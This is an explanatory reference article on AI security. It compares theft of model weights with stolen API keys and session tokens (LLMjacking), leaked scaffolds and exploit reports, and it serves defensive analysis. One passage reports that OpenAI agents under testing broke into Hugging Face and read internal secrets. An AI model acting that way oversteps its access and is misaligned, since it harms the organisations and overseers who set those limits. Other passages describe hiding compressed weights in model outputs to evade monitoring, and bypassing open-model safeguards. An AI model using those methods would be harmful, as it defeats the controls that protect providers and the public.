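# Can an AI model be misused without its weights leaking? Stolen access tokens, internal prompts and exploit reports

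## What model weights are, and what else can leak

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them. The weights and a much shorter description of how they connect, called the architecture, make up the model. The weights are stored in files, which a thief can copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking the company that trained it.

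Security plans for advanced AI therefore centre on preventing those files from leaking. Yet nearly everyone who uses a leading commercial model, including those who misuse it, does so without access to its weights. They reach the model through a provider, with a password or a key, and receive text in return. An attacker can steal the key, the instructions and software that make the model good at a particular job, or the text it has already produced, which may describe an unfixed flaw in somebody's server.

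### One request, from key to answer

A programmer at a shipping company might ask an AI coding assistant to check the company's booking server for security flaws. The assistant is a program on her laptop that sends her request to the provider's application programming interface (API), the address where the provider's computers accept requests from other software.

The request includes an access token, which is any secret that lets its holder use a model through its provider. Hers is an API key, a long string of characters that her employer received when it opened an account. A cloud credential or a logged-in browser session would also work. The provider looks up the key, finds the shipping company's account and bills it. The provider cannot tell from the key alone who is using it, which is why there is a market for stolen keys. Using or reselling AI access stolen from a paying customer is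 called LLMjacking. Most copies of the key are on the customer's side, in configuration files and on laptops that the provider does not control.

The assistant adds several pages of text to the programmer's one sentence before sending it to the model. It starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Here the system prompt might tell the model to review code for security flaws and give the file and line of each. The assistant then adds the relevant files and a list of tools the model may use. The prompts, tools and control software that let a model work through a long task are called its scaffold. For example, a scaffold may run a loop in which the model opens a file, runs a test, reads the error and tries again, perhaps forty times. This scaffold runs on the laptop, while others run on the provider's servers. Either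 way, a scaffold is ordinary text and code, often small enough to email.

A request that reaches the provider is subject to safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that the provider places around a model. One example is a filter that blocks requests for ransomware. Another is a rule that only vetted security firms may use a certain model, or a version of it with fewer filters. A model under such a rule is a restricted model.

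The model then runs, a step engineers call inference. The provider's servers, which hold the weights in the memory of specialised chips, turn the request into numbers and combine these with the weights in layer after layer of arithmetic. The result is a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete, using computing power each time. The programmer receives only text, and the weights stay on the provider's servers.

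Suppose the model correctly answers that outsiders can read customer records through a mistake in the booking server, and includes ten lines of code that prove it. That answer is an exploit report, a document describing a software flaw, with anything from its location to a working attack. The flaw is a zero-day while no fix is available, and an n-day once it is public or fixed but not yet patched everywhere. The report is now in the programmer's inbox and probably in her company's bug tracker. If the provider logs requests and answers, its logs also contain a copy, along with the system prompt and the source code sent with the question.

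The value of a stolen asset to an attacker depends on its uplift, which is what the attacker can do with it beyond what their best existing alternative allows. A stolen key to a model that anyone can rent for a few dollars gives little more than free use under somebody else's name, but a key to a restricted model with no public equal may give a lot. The value also depends on revocation time, which is the time from the theft until the owner makes the asset useless. The shipping company can cancel its key minutes after noticing the theft, while repairing its server takes longer. If a file of weights is copied, the owner may never be able to make the copy useless.

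### Why security planning settled on the weights

The American research organisation RAND made the fullest early case for guarding weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked what it would take to stop attackers at every level of capability from stealing a leading model's weights.

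RAND's argument is partly that stealing the weights spares an attacker the expense of training a model. To rebuild a model from nothing, an attacker needs the data, algorithms and computing power that went into it, and RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run stolen weights, the attacker needs the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power for inference. In 2024, RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand fragments of text, or roughly two-thirds of a cent per thousand words. (RAND's text has "per word", which must be a slip.) Nobody else then controls how the thief uses the model. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that many safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove those safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

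The rest of RAND's argument is about what a company can realistically guard. Weights run to terabytes, so a transfer is easier to notice and block. Most staff who work with them don't need to read or copy the whole file. The architecture is far smaller, many more people must know it, and an engineer can memorize it. Training data often comes from public sources. These are sensible reasons to start with the weights, but they are partly about convenience, and they leave open how much harm the other assets could do.

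RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, hidden listening devices, compromised suppliers, bribery and, in the most extreme case, military takeover. For each class of attacker, the experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation using it was to succeed against an average technology company. They rated eight of the 38 as likely infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Others are available to almost anyone, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says gives full remote control of a device.

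Two entries on RAND's list directly concern assets other than weights. One is stolen credentials, which the list includes as a step toward obtaining the weights. This is different from stealing a credential that only lets its holder use the model. The other is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it takes on some of its abilities. RAND includes it because the attacker ends up with something like the original model without opening the weights file.

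RAND defined a security level for each of the five attacker classes. Each level should hold off its class, has a benchmark of minimum measures, and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
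| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Interfaces that make copying hard, a limit on queries per credential, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while in use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the few most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

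RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state operation.

RAND's stated scope excludes the confidentiality of architecture, training data and source code, the integrity and availability of the model, and planning for the harm after a theft. It also excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs, which is the route a person with a stolen key would take. (RAND took up algorithmic insights in a later report.) The benchmarks do contain a category for the network and "other (nonweight) sensitive assets", but it consists mostly of general hygiene, such as software updates, strong passwords and supplier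 reviews. These measures protect keys and prompts along with everything else on the network, but they don't identify which of a company's prompts or reports deserve more protection than the rest.

### What developers have promised to protect

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that links a model's dangers to the precautions the company will take. When RAND published its security levels, such policies often named the attackers a model should withstand but gave no concrete plan for withstanding them. RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

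*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. It uses a scheme that puts security under "containment measures", defined as information security controls against theft of the model or against a model copying itself out. Filters, usage monitoring and other guards against misuse come under "deployment measures". A stolen access key fits neither category well. Containment has not failed, because the thief has not taken the model, but the thief is using an honest customer's account, which makes the misuse harder for deployment measures to catch. A leaked scaffold or exploit report has no obvious place in either category.

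Some companies' commitments cover more than weights. Stelling and colleagues quote one that also covers code and training environments, though not customers' keys or the model's finished output. The written commitments are also thin, with a median score of 21% for the part of the frameworks that deals with precautions. This score measures how much the companies have put in writing, and a company may well do more in practice than it promises.

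The wording of a developer's framework matters because the law now relies on it. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, as Stelling and colleagues note, sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Those fines would seem not to cover an asset that the framework never mentions.

In April 2026, a group of US senators wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage, and asked about more than the weights. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they asked Amazon how many Chinese nationals on its staff had privileged access to "weights or weight-adjacent assets". The phrase is vague, but it implies that a spy could want something besides the weights themselves. Senator Banks's office (2026) says the senators also asked whether the companies could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether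 they had policies for telling the government about threats they detect.

### The public record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also found that some developers had committed to securing weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, while others had made no public security commitment.

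That finding seems to conflict with RAND's count of at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The two are probably consistent because these were leaks rather than break-ins. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers and Mistral had given a model to early customers, and the copies apparently got out through people who had permission to hold them. The distinction offers defenders little reassurance, since leaked weights are as usable as stolen ones.

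Reporting since December 2025 has added more suspicion than proof. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, reports that congressman Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights. Alper wrote that few thefts of weights are known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' outputs. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" there were Chinese spies inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. He has worked at both companies, which gives the claim some weight, but it is an estimate about spies and not evidence that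 anyone has taken a model. The absence of confirmed cases is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a competent thief would try to leave no trace.

Assets other than weights have also leaked. Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that OpenAI believed the hacker took no training data, algorithms or customer data. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents obtained production credentials there and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also breached OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

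Unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos with the help of information from a breach at a recruitment company, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. They did not need the model's weights to use it. Which harms, then, do require the weights?

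## What stolen weights give an attacker that stolen access does not

A thief who copies a model's weights has a working copy of the model, whereas a stolen access token only lets the thief use someone else's account until that account is closed. The table compares the two thefts, assuming the token belongs to an ordinary customer.

| | Stolen weights | Stolen access token |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the computing power? | The thief | The provider, at the victim's expense |
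| Do the safeguards stay on? | Only the refusals trained into the weights, which the thief can remove | Yes, as they apply to the victim's account |
| Can the owner see the use? | No | Yes, if the provider keeps and checks logs |
| Can the owner cut it off? | No | Yes, within minutes of noticing |
| Can the thief retrain the model? | Yes | No, beyond any retraining the provider sells as a service |
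| How hard is the theft? | The thief must break into a guarded server and get a very large file out | The thief must copy a short string, often from a customer's laptop |

### Who runs the model

Computing power is the only thing on this list that comes with a stolen token but not with stolen weights. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the models' size, so it is hard to say exactly how much computing power a weight thief needs. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, give a rough idea. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests them on servers it sets up itself. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran a model from the Chinese company Z.ai on cloud servers with Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips. It stored each weight in eight bits, half the original size, as Z.ai also seems to do.

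Some open models are very large. According to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese company Moonshot puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class (a parameter is one weight). At eight bits each, three trillion weights fill about 3 terabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 22 chips, which fit in three standard eight-chip servers. These servers are expensive to buy but not to rent for a few weeks, and an organised criminal group could probably afford that.

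Three servers can run the model for only a small team. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run "millions" of copies. Someone who steals the weights but has no large data centre gets the model's abilities but can't run it at anything near that scale. Someone who steals an access token uses the provider's machines, up to the spending and speed limits of the victim's account.

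### Control after the theft

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. The same would apply to a thief using a stolen token, although the thief's requests would be mixed in with an honest customer's.

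An attacker who steals the weights can run the model without the filters, logs and account checks on the provider's servers. Google DeepMind (2025) gave this as a reason for its stricter security recommendations: "access to model weights allows removal of most safeguards." CAISI likewise says that users can get around an open-weight model's safeguards by hosting it themselves, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

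*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) adds that a thief could misuse the model on a large scale or use it to automate AI research. Automated research matters most to a rival developer or a government, which can use the stolen model as the starting point for its next one. A token holder can't alter the model but can still train another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

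Someone who steals weights may also get a model that customers can't use yet. Delaney and colleagues note that developers run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also have "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. A customer's token gives no access to any of these models, though an employee's might. A thief with the weights of a helpful-only version would start with fewer safeguards than those assumed in the table.

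### Getting the file out

RAND counted the large size of the weights as an advantage for defenders. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a thief could shrink the file. Companies already compress models up to about fourfold, but they need the compressed model to run quickly. A thief can accept a file that won't run until someone spends time and computing power repairing it.

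Brown and colleagues assumed a model about the size of GPT-4, which they put at 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes. Compressing it 32-fold would leave about 113 gigabytes. They also assumed that the attacker was already inside the server and could read the weights, but that the defender inspected all outgoing traffic. The attacker would therefore have to hide pieces of the compressed file in the model's ordinary answers to accounts the attacker controls. The number of days needed is the size of that file divided by the amount the attacker can hide each day.

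How long the theft takes depends heavily on what the model normally sends out. With 200,000 accounts, the paper's highest figure, and text-only answers, stealing the full file would take about 6,000 days and the compressed one about 190. If each account also received one image a day, the full file would take about 118 days and the compressed one under four. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1% chance of detection per day. At that rate, a thief limited to text would finish unnoticed about once in 400 tries with the full file and about five times in six with the compressed one.

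It is less clear how well the stolen model would work after compression. Brown and colleagues measured accuracy only on two small models, using a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its original training used. Its score fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits, it scored 48.4%. The score of a model of 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits. The larger model got only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain the difference. The 32-fold compression figure means half a bit per weight, and nobody has shown that a leading model compressed that far would still be a leading model.

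*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme meant to lengthen a covert theft of weights from minutes or hours to days or years. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a server held that copy. The mark survived ordinary retraining, but they did not test it against a thief trying to erase it. The mark could help an owner trace a theft, but it would not stop anyone from running the model.

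None of these estimates covers the break-in, which is probably the hardest part. But attackers have a growing number of places to attempt one. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that companies train models on tightly controlled machines but serve them from rented chips and shared data centres in many locations. The same weights file then stays on those machines unchanged through millions of requests.

### A simple way to compare leaks

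The following formula is this reference's own illustration and not a published measure. It estimates how many successful attacks a leak makes possible:

**expected successes = attempts per hour × hours until revoked × share not blocked × chance of success per attempt**

A stolen token mainly lets a thief make more attempts, because the victim pays for them. It also raises the chance of success if the model is better than anything the thief could otherwise use. The thief can use the token only until it is revoked, and the provider's safeguards block some attempts. Stolen weights remove both limits, but the number of attempts then depends on the thief's own chips.

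A leaked scaffold raises the chance of success on whatever model the attacker already has, and its owner can't take it back. An exploit report may bring the chance of success close to 100% against any server with the flaw it describes, and an attacker may not need a model to use it. The report becomes less useful as the owners of those servers install a fix.

Suppose a criminal group spends six weeks, or about 1,000 hours, trying to break into small companies. All the numbers here are invented.

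| What the group uses | Attempts per hour | Hours | Share not blocked | Chance per attempt | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model on rented chips | 2 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.5% | 10 |
| A stolen token for a better model | 20 | 24 | 50% | 2% | 4.8 |
| Stolen weights of the better model, on the same rented chips | 2 | 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 40 |

The group could expect ten successes from the open model without stealing anything, so the stolen weights add 30, not 40. The token adds 4.8, since the group can use it alongside the open model. A leaked scaffold that doubled the open model's chance of success would add ten, about twice as many as the token.

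The number of successes the token produces depends mostly on how quickly someone cancels it. If the victim took 200 hours (just over eight days) to notice, the token would produce 40 successes, as many as the weights produce in six weeks, compared with 0.2 if the victim took one hour.

The formula counts every success equally, although one break-in at a hospital may matter more than 40 at small shops. It also treats the factors as independent, but a thief who makes more attempts per hour will probably lose the token sooner.

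### How long the advantage lasts

The first row of that table changes as open-weight models improve. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

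On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and DeepSeek's model matched one released five months before it. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, and DeepSeek's model did worse. AISI relies less on the network results because it has fewer such tests.

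If the open model in the example caught up with the stolen one, its chance of success would rise to 2% and the group could expect 40 successes without any theft. The stolen weights would then add nothing. The token would still add 4.8 successes, but only because the victim was paying for the extra attempts, which may not save the group much. At the prices AISI used, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

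The gap varies widely between tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers an open model stronger than GLM-5.2. On a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Another test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into attacks. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. For that kind of work, almost all of an attacker's capability would have come from stolen access to a leading model, even though an open model was close behind on easier tasks.

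Later results don't settle whether the gap is still closing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could. They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but if they are right, a criminal who can download GLM-5.3 has little need to steal a model just to avoid safeguards.

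The gap could also widen if developers hold abilities back. Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Straits Times reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without that change. Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot has checked these figures.

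### Are the weights becoming less important?

Someone can accept all of this about the gap and still put weight theft in a class of its own. A five-month lead is long enough to do serious damage, and an open model catching up in month six doesn't undo it. A thief can also pass the weights on, which gives everybody the same advantage. AISI describes the loss of control over a published model as permanent, and the same is true of a stolen one once copies spread. The worry is strongest when the thief is a government with its own data centres. It would have enough chips to run the model on a large scale and the staff to keep improving it, and nobody outside would notice what it was doing.

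Ord made the best counterargument in early 2025. Suppose developers stop increasing the computing power used for training and instead get better results by letting the model work a hundred times longer on each task. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a model of roughly GPT-4's level, which Ord estimated was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would cost far more than the training had if the thief used the model as widely as its owner did.

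Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times more inference helps about as much as five times more computing power in training. The gains from inference are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, and an exploit is easy to check because it either works or it doesn't. If Ord's scenario came true, an attacker's success would depend more on how much money was spent running the model. That would make weights less attractive to steal and tokens more so, since someone else pays for the inference when an attacker uses a stolen token.

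A related argument is that results increasingly come from everything built around a model. Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's safety framework on "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone." The phrase concerns AI that speeds up AI research, not hacking, and Google DeepMind did not conclude from it that weights need less protection. The same framework recommended security level 4 for models that could automate such research. Version 3.1, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, also raised the security level for misuse risks to "2+", according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

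An AISI test from late 2026 gives some evidence for each side. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, as a weight thief would. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research section in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

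The newest model did the most for the least money, the opposite of what we would expect from Ord's scenario. At $168 per attempt, inference is also not much of an obstacle to a thief. But AISI thought better scaffolding, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results, so the weights were not all that mattered. The test was also easier than a real attack, because no human defenders were watching and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

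How much an attacker gains from stolen weights depends largely on how developers spend their computing power. Ord also considers a case in which they use it to produce better training material. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. It ran its model thousands of times before each move, and its developers then trained the model to predict the chosen move directly. These gains end up in the weights, where a thief can take them. The drop in cost between the two Astra models looks more like this case, although lower prices or better software could also explain part of it.

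If that pattern continues, a government that wants to develop a stolen model further will still need the weights. A criminal group that wants a few weeks of break-ins needs them much less, because a stolen access token may work nearly as well, as long as nobody cancels it.

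## Stolen access tokens: how they are taken, used and resold

Criminals have bought and sold stolen AI logins since ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, according to Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, quoted in Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026). In May 2024, the security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for attacks that used stolen cloud credentials. It calculated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day, which *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) identifies as a modelled worst case. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the possible loss at over $100,000 a day.

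Real bills have since reached that level. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, and Mandiant, Google's incident response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Mandiant had dealt with several cases that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes charges of over $100,000 in a day and totals of up to $1 million before the thieves lost access. Mandiant mostly hears from companies that have noticed a problem, so its cases are probably more expensive than most.

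### Where the tokens come from

Some victims publish their keys by accident, for example by leaving a key in code they post on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a group that collected AI keys from GitHub. A key can also become dangerous after its owner has published it. *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that researchers at Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys online. It attributes the problem to a change at Google, after which keys that companies had created for services such as Google Maps also work for Google's AI models.

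Thieves take other tokens with infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, API keys and session tokens from infected computers. A website gives the browser a session token after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. A thief with a working copy can use the account without the password or the code sent to the victim's phone.

Sellers of this data give some of it away as advertising. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the login company Okta, analyses one such giveaway, a 7-gigabyte collection that a seller posted on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The collection held data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta searched it for session tokens from companies that offer AI and counted how many had not yet expired.

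| Provider | Session tokens | Not yet expired | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (all services) | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft (all services) | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon (all services) | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Cursor (an AI coding tool) | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta's conclusion that most of the infected computers held AI-related session tokens depends on counting Google tokens, which were on 71% of the computers. A Google token opens Gmail as well as Google's AI model Gemini, and many of these people may never have used Gemini. The Microsoft and Amazon rows have the same problem. Anthropic's row is more informative. Its tokens were on 7% of the computers, and 29% of those tokens had not expired. OpenAI has no row because its tokens use an encrypted format, which Okta counted separately. Okta found 2,937 login tokens in that format, most of them from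 OpenAI.

Okta judged the session tokens by their expiry dates and doesn't describe testing whether any still worked. Providers can cancel a session early, so some of the unexpired tokens were probably unusable. But this was one small free sample, and sellers presumably keep the better data for paying customers.

The collection also contained 24 API keys that were still valid, or one for every 245 computers. That is not many, but a stolen API key can cost its owner much more than a stolen chat subscription, which has usage limits. Okta says newer infostealers look specifically for the files in which AI tools store their keys.

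In the cases Google describes, however, thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. A cloud account lets a company rent everything from storage to AI models. Several victims had their AI services switched off until the intruders switched them on, so a company can receive an enormous AI bill without using AI itself. In a similar case CrowdStrike saw in May 2026, according to Business Standard's *LLMJacking*, an attacker obtained a cloud key that did not allow access to AI models, then gained wider permissions before using the models.

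Thieves can also steal keys through the tools that programmers use. LiteLLM is a popular program for sending requests to several AI providers, so it often has access to keys for all of them. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM and several other tools. The group had added code that stole credentials from people who installed the tools, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). It made money by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. Google thought the LiteLLM compromise could have exposed many AI keys, but it gave no count and did not report that anyone resold them.

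### From one stolen key to a resale service

A thief first has to check whether a stolen key works. The group that collected keys from GitHub did this with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. The first sign of a theft may therefore be a few cents of unexplained use.

The thief can then use the key or pass it on to a reseller, which Google calls an "LLM Mixer". A mixer collects stolen keys from many victims and puts them behind a single address. Customers pay the mixer and send it their requests. The mixer forwards each request through one of the stolen accounts, tracks each customer's usage, and returns the answer. The customers never see the stolen keys, and the provider sees only requests from the victim's account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that in one investigation, Google found one group breaking into a company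 while a second group ran the resale.

LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports discounts of up to 97% on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while Techzine gives 40% to 60% for an earlier campaign. These figures probably describe different goods, since a chat login that may soon stop working is worth less than steady access through a mixer. Infor.pl reports that average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026. An adviser at Google told Infor.pl that criminals will pay for company accounts but offer little for private ones.

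The sellers also operate like ordinary online shops. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes round-the-clock customer support, money-back guarantees and bulk discounts. Gizmodo's example of a marketplace for stolen access is a service called Poison Claude, but it seems to have sold free credit instead. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that it advertised accounts filled with the credit that cloud companies give to new customers. Poison Claude charged 5% to 15% of the official price, and a mistake in its setup revealed that it had 881 users.

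This second kind of business breaks the providers' rules and may well be fraud, but no customer gets a bill for somebody else's use. Okta found discounts of 70% to 90% in this market, about as good as many offers of stolen access, so anyone who wants cheap AI and doesn't mind breaking rules has an alternative to stolen keys.

Buyers in both markets also take risks. Okta points out that the seller can read everything they send. The seller can also advertise a leading model and supply a cheaper one without the customer noticing, so an attacker who buys stolen access to get a better model may not get it.

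### A million-dollar bill

Google's most detailed example is a mixer called Jet Night, which sold an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250. One of the thieves who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million.

Half a million calls in eight hours is about 17 per second. If all the charges came from those calls, they cost about $2 each on average. That is high, but possible if customers were sending whole software projects for the model to read.

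The $1 million may also cover more than those eight hours. Infor.pl gives the number of calls and the size of the bill as separate facts, and the report's summary gives figures of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. If the eight hours cost only $100,000, the average call cost 20 cents, so the evidence supports an average of roughly 20 cents to $2 per call. TechRadar says that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but nothing it quotes from Google supports that speed.

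The case also shows how little of the victim's loss ends up with the criminals. At $60 a month per customer, Jet Night would need more than 16,000 customers to take in $1 million a month. Poison Claude had fewer than 900 customers, and if Jet Night were about the same size, it would earn about $54,000 a month. These numbers are consistent with Google's belief that Jet Night could profit only by using stolen keys.

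Requests came much faster in CrowdStrike's case from May 2026. Once the attacker had access to the models, nearly 200,000 requests went through the account in two minutes, or about 1,700 per second. They varied in length and went to several models in several regions, so CrowdStrike thinks many came from a reseller's customers. The cloud provider's automatic rate limit then restricted further requests.

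### Discovery and revocation

Key theft can hurt small companies as much as large ones. A three-person company in Mexico normally spent $180 a month on Google's cloud services. In February 2026, somebody used its stolen API key to run up a bill of $82,314 in 48 hours. The company asked Google for relief and says it received none, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, which draws on a Reddit post by one of the company's developers.

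Individual users may do better when their access is stolen. In 2026, infostealers also hijacked people's Claude sessions and used up service the victims had paid for. According to the OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026), Anthropic cut off the hijacked sessions, removed the stored payment cards and refunded the victims. This text is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so some details may be inaccurate.

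Cancelling the stolen key doesn't always end the theft, because any other access the intruder has set up stays in place. Some intruders in Google's cases made new keys or added hidden accounts, including one disguised as an internal billing tool.

Revoking stolen keys hurts resellers. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, and Google thinks the likely cause was victims cancelling their keys. But customers may not lose access for long, because LB.ua reports that some sellers promise a free replacement if a provider blocks an account.

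In the previous section's invented example, one token lasted 24 hours and produced 4.8 successful break-ins. If a reseller supplied ten such tokens one after another, the total would rise to 48, more than the stolen weights produced. The time one victim takes to cancel a key therefore determines how long that victim keeps paying, but it is a poor guide to how long an attacker can keep using the model.

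The known cases also involve heavy use. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig said that a thief who doesn't use an extremely large amount may go unnoticed. Resellers are easy to spot because they want as much use as possible from a key before it stops working. A hacking group that makes only a few dozen requests a day with a key stolen from a company that makes thousands could probably keep its access for much longer. We should therefore expect to know least about such groups, though they matter most for security.

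### What people do with stolen access

Most of the available evidence points to ordinary uses of stolen access. Sysdig's 2024 report describes people who wanted free AI for themselves, and sellers whose customers included organisations in sanctioned countries and people banned by a provider. Okta found much the same reasons among buyers of cheap access in 2026. Many of these buyers are in China, where people often can't use the leading American models directly. Chinese-language sellers seem to be more numerous and much larger than English-language ones.

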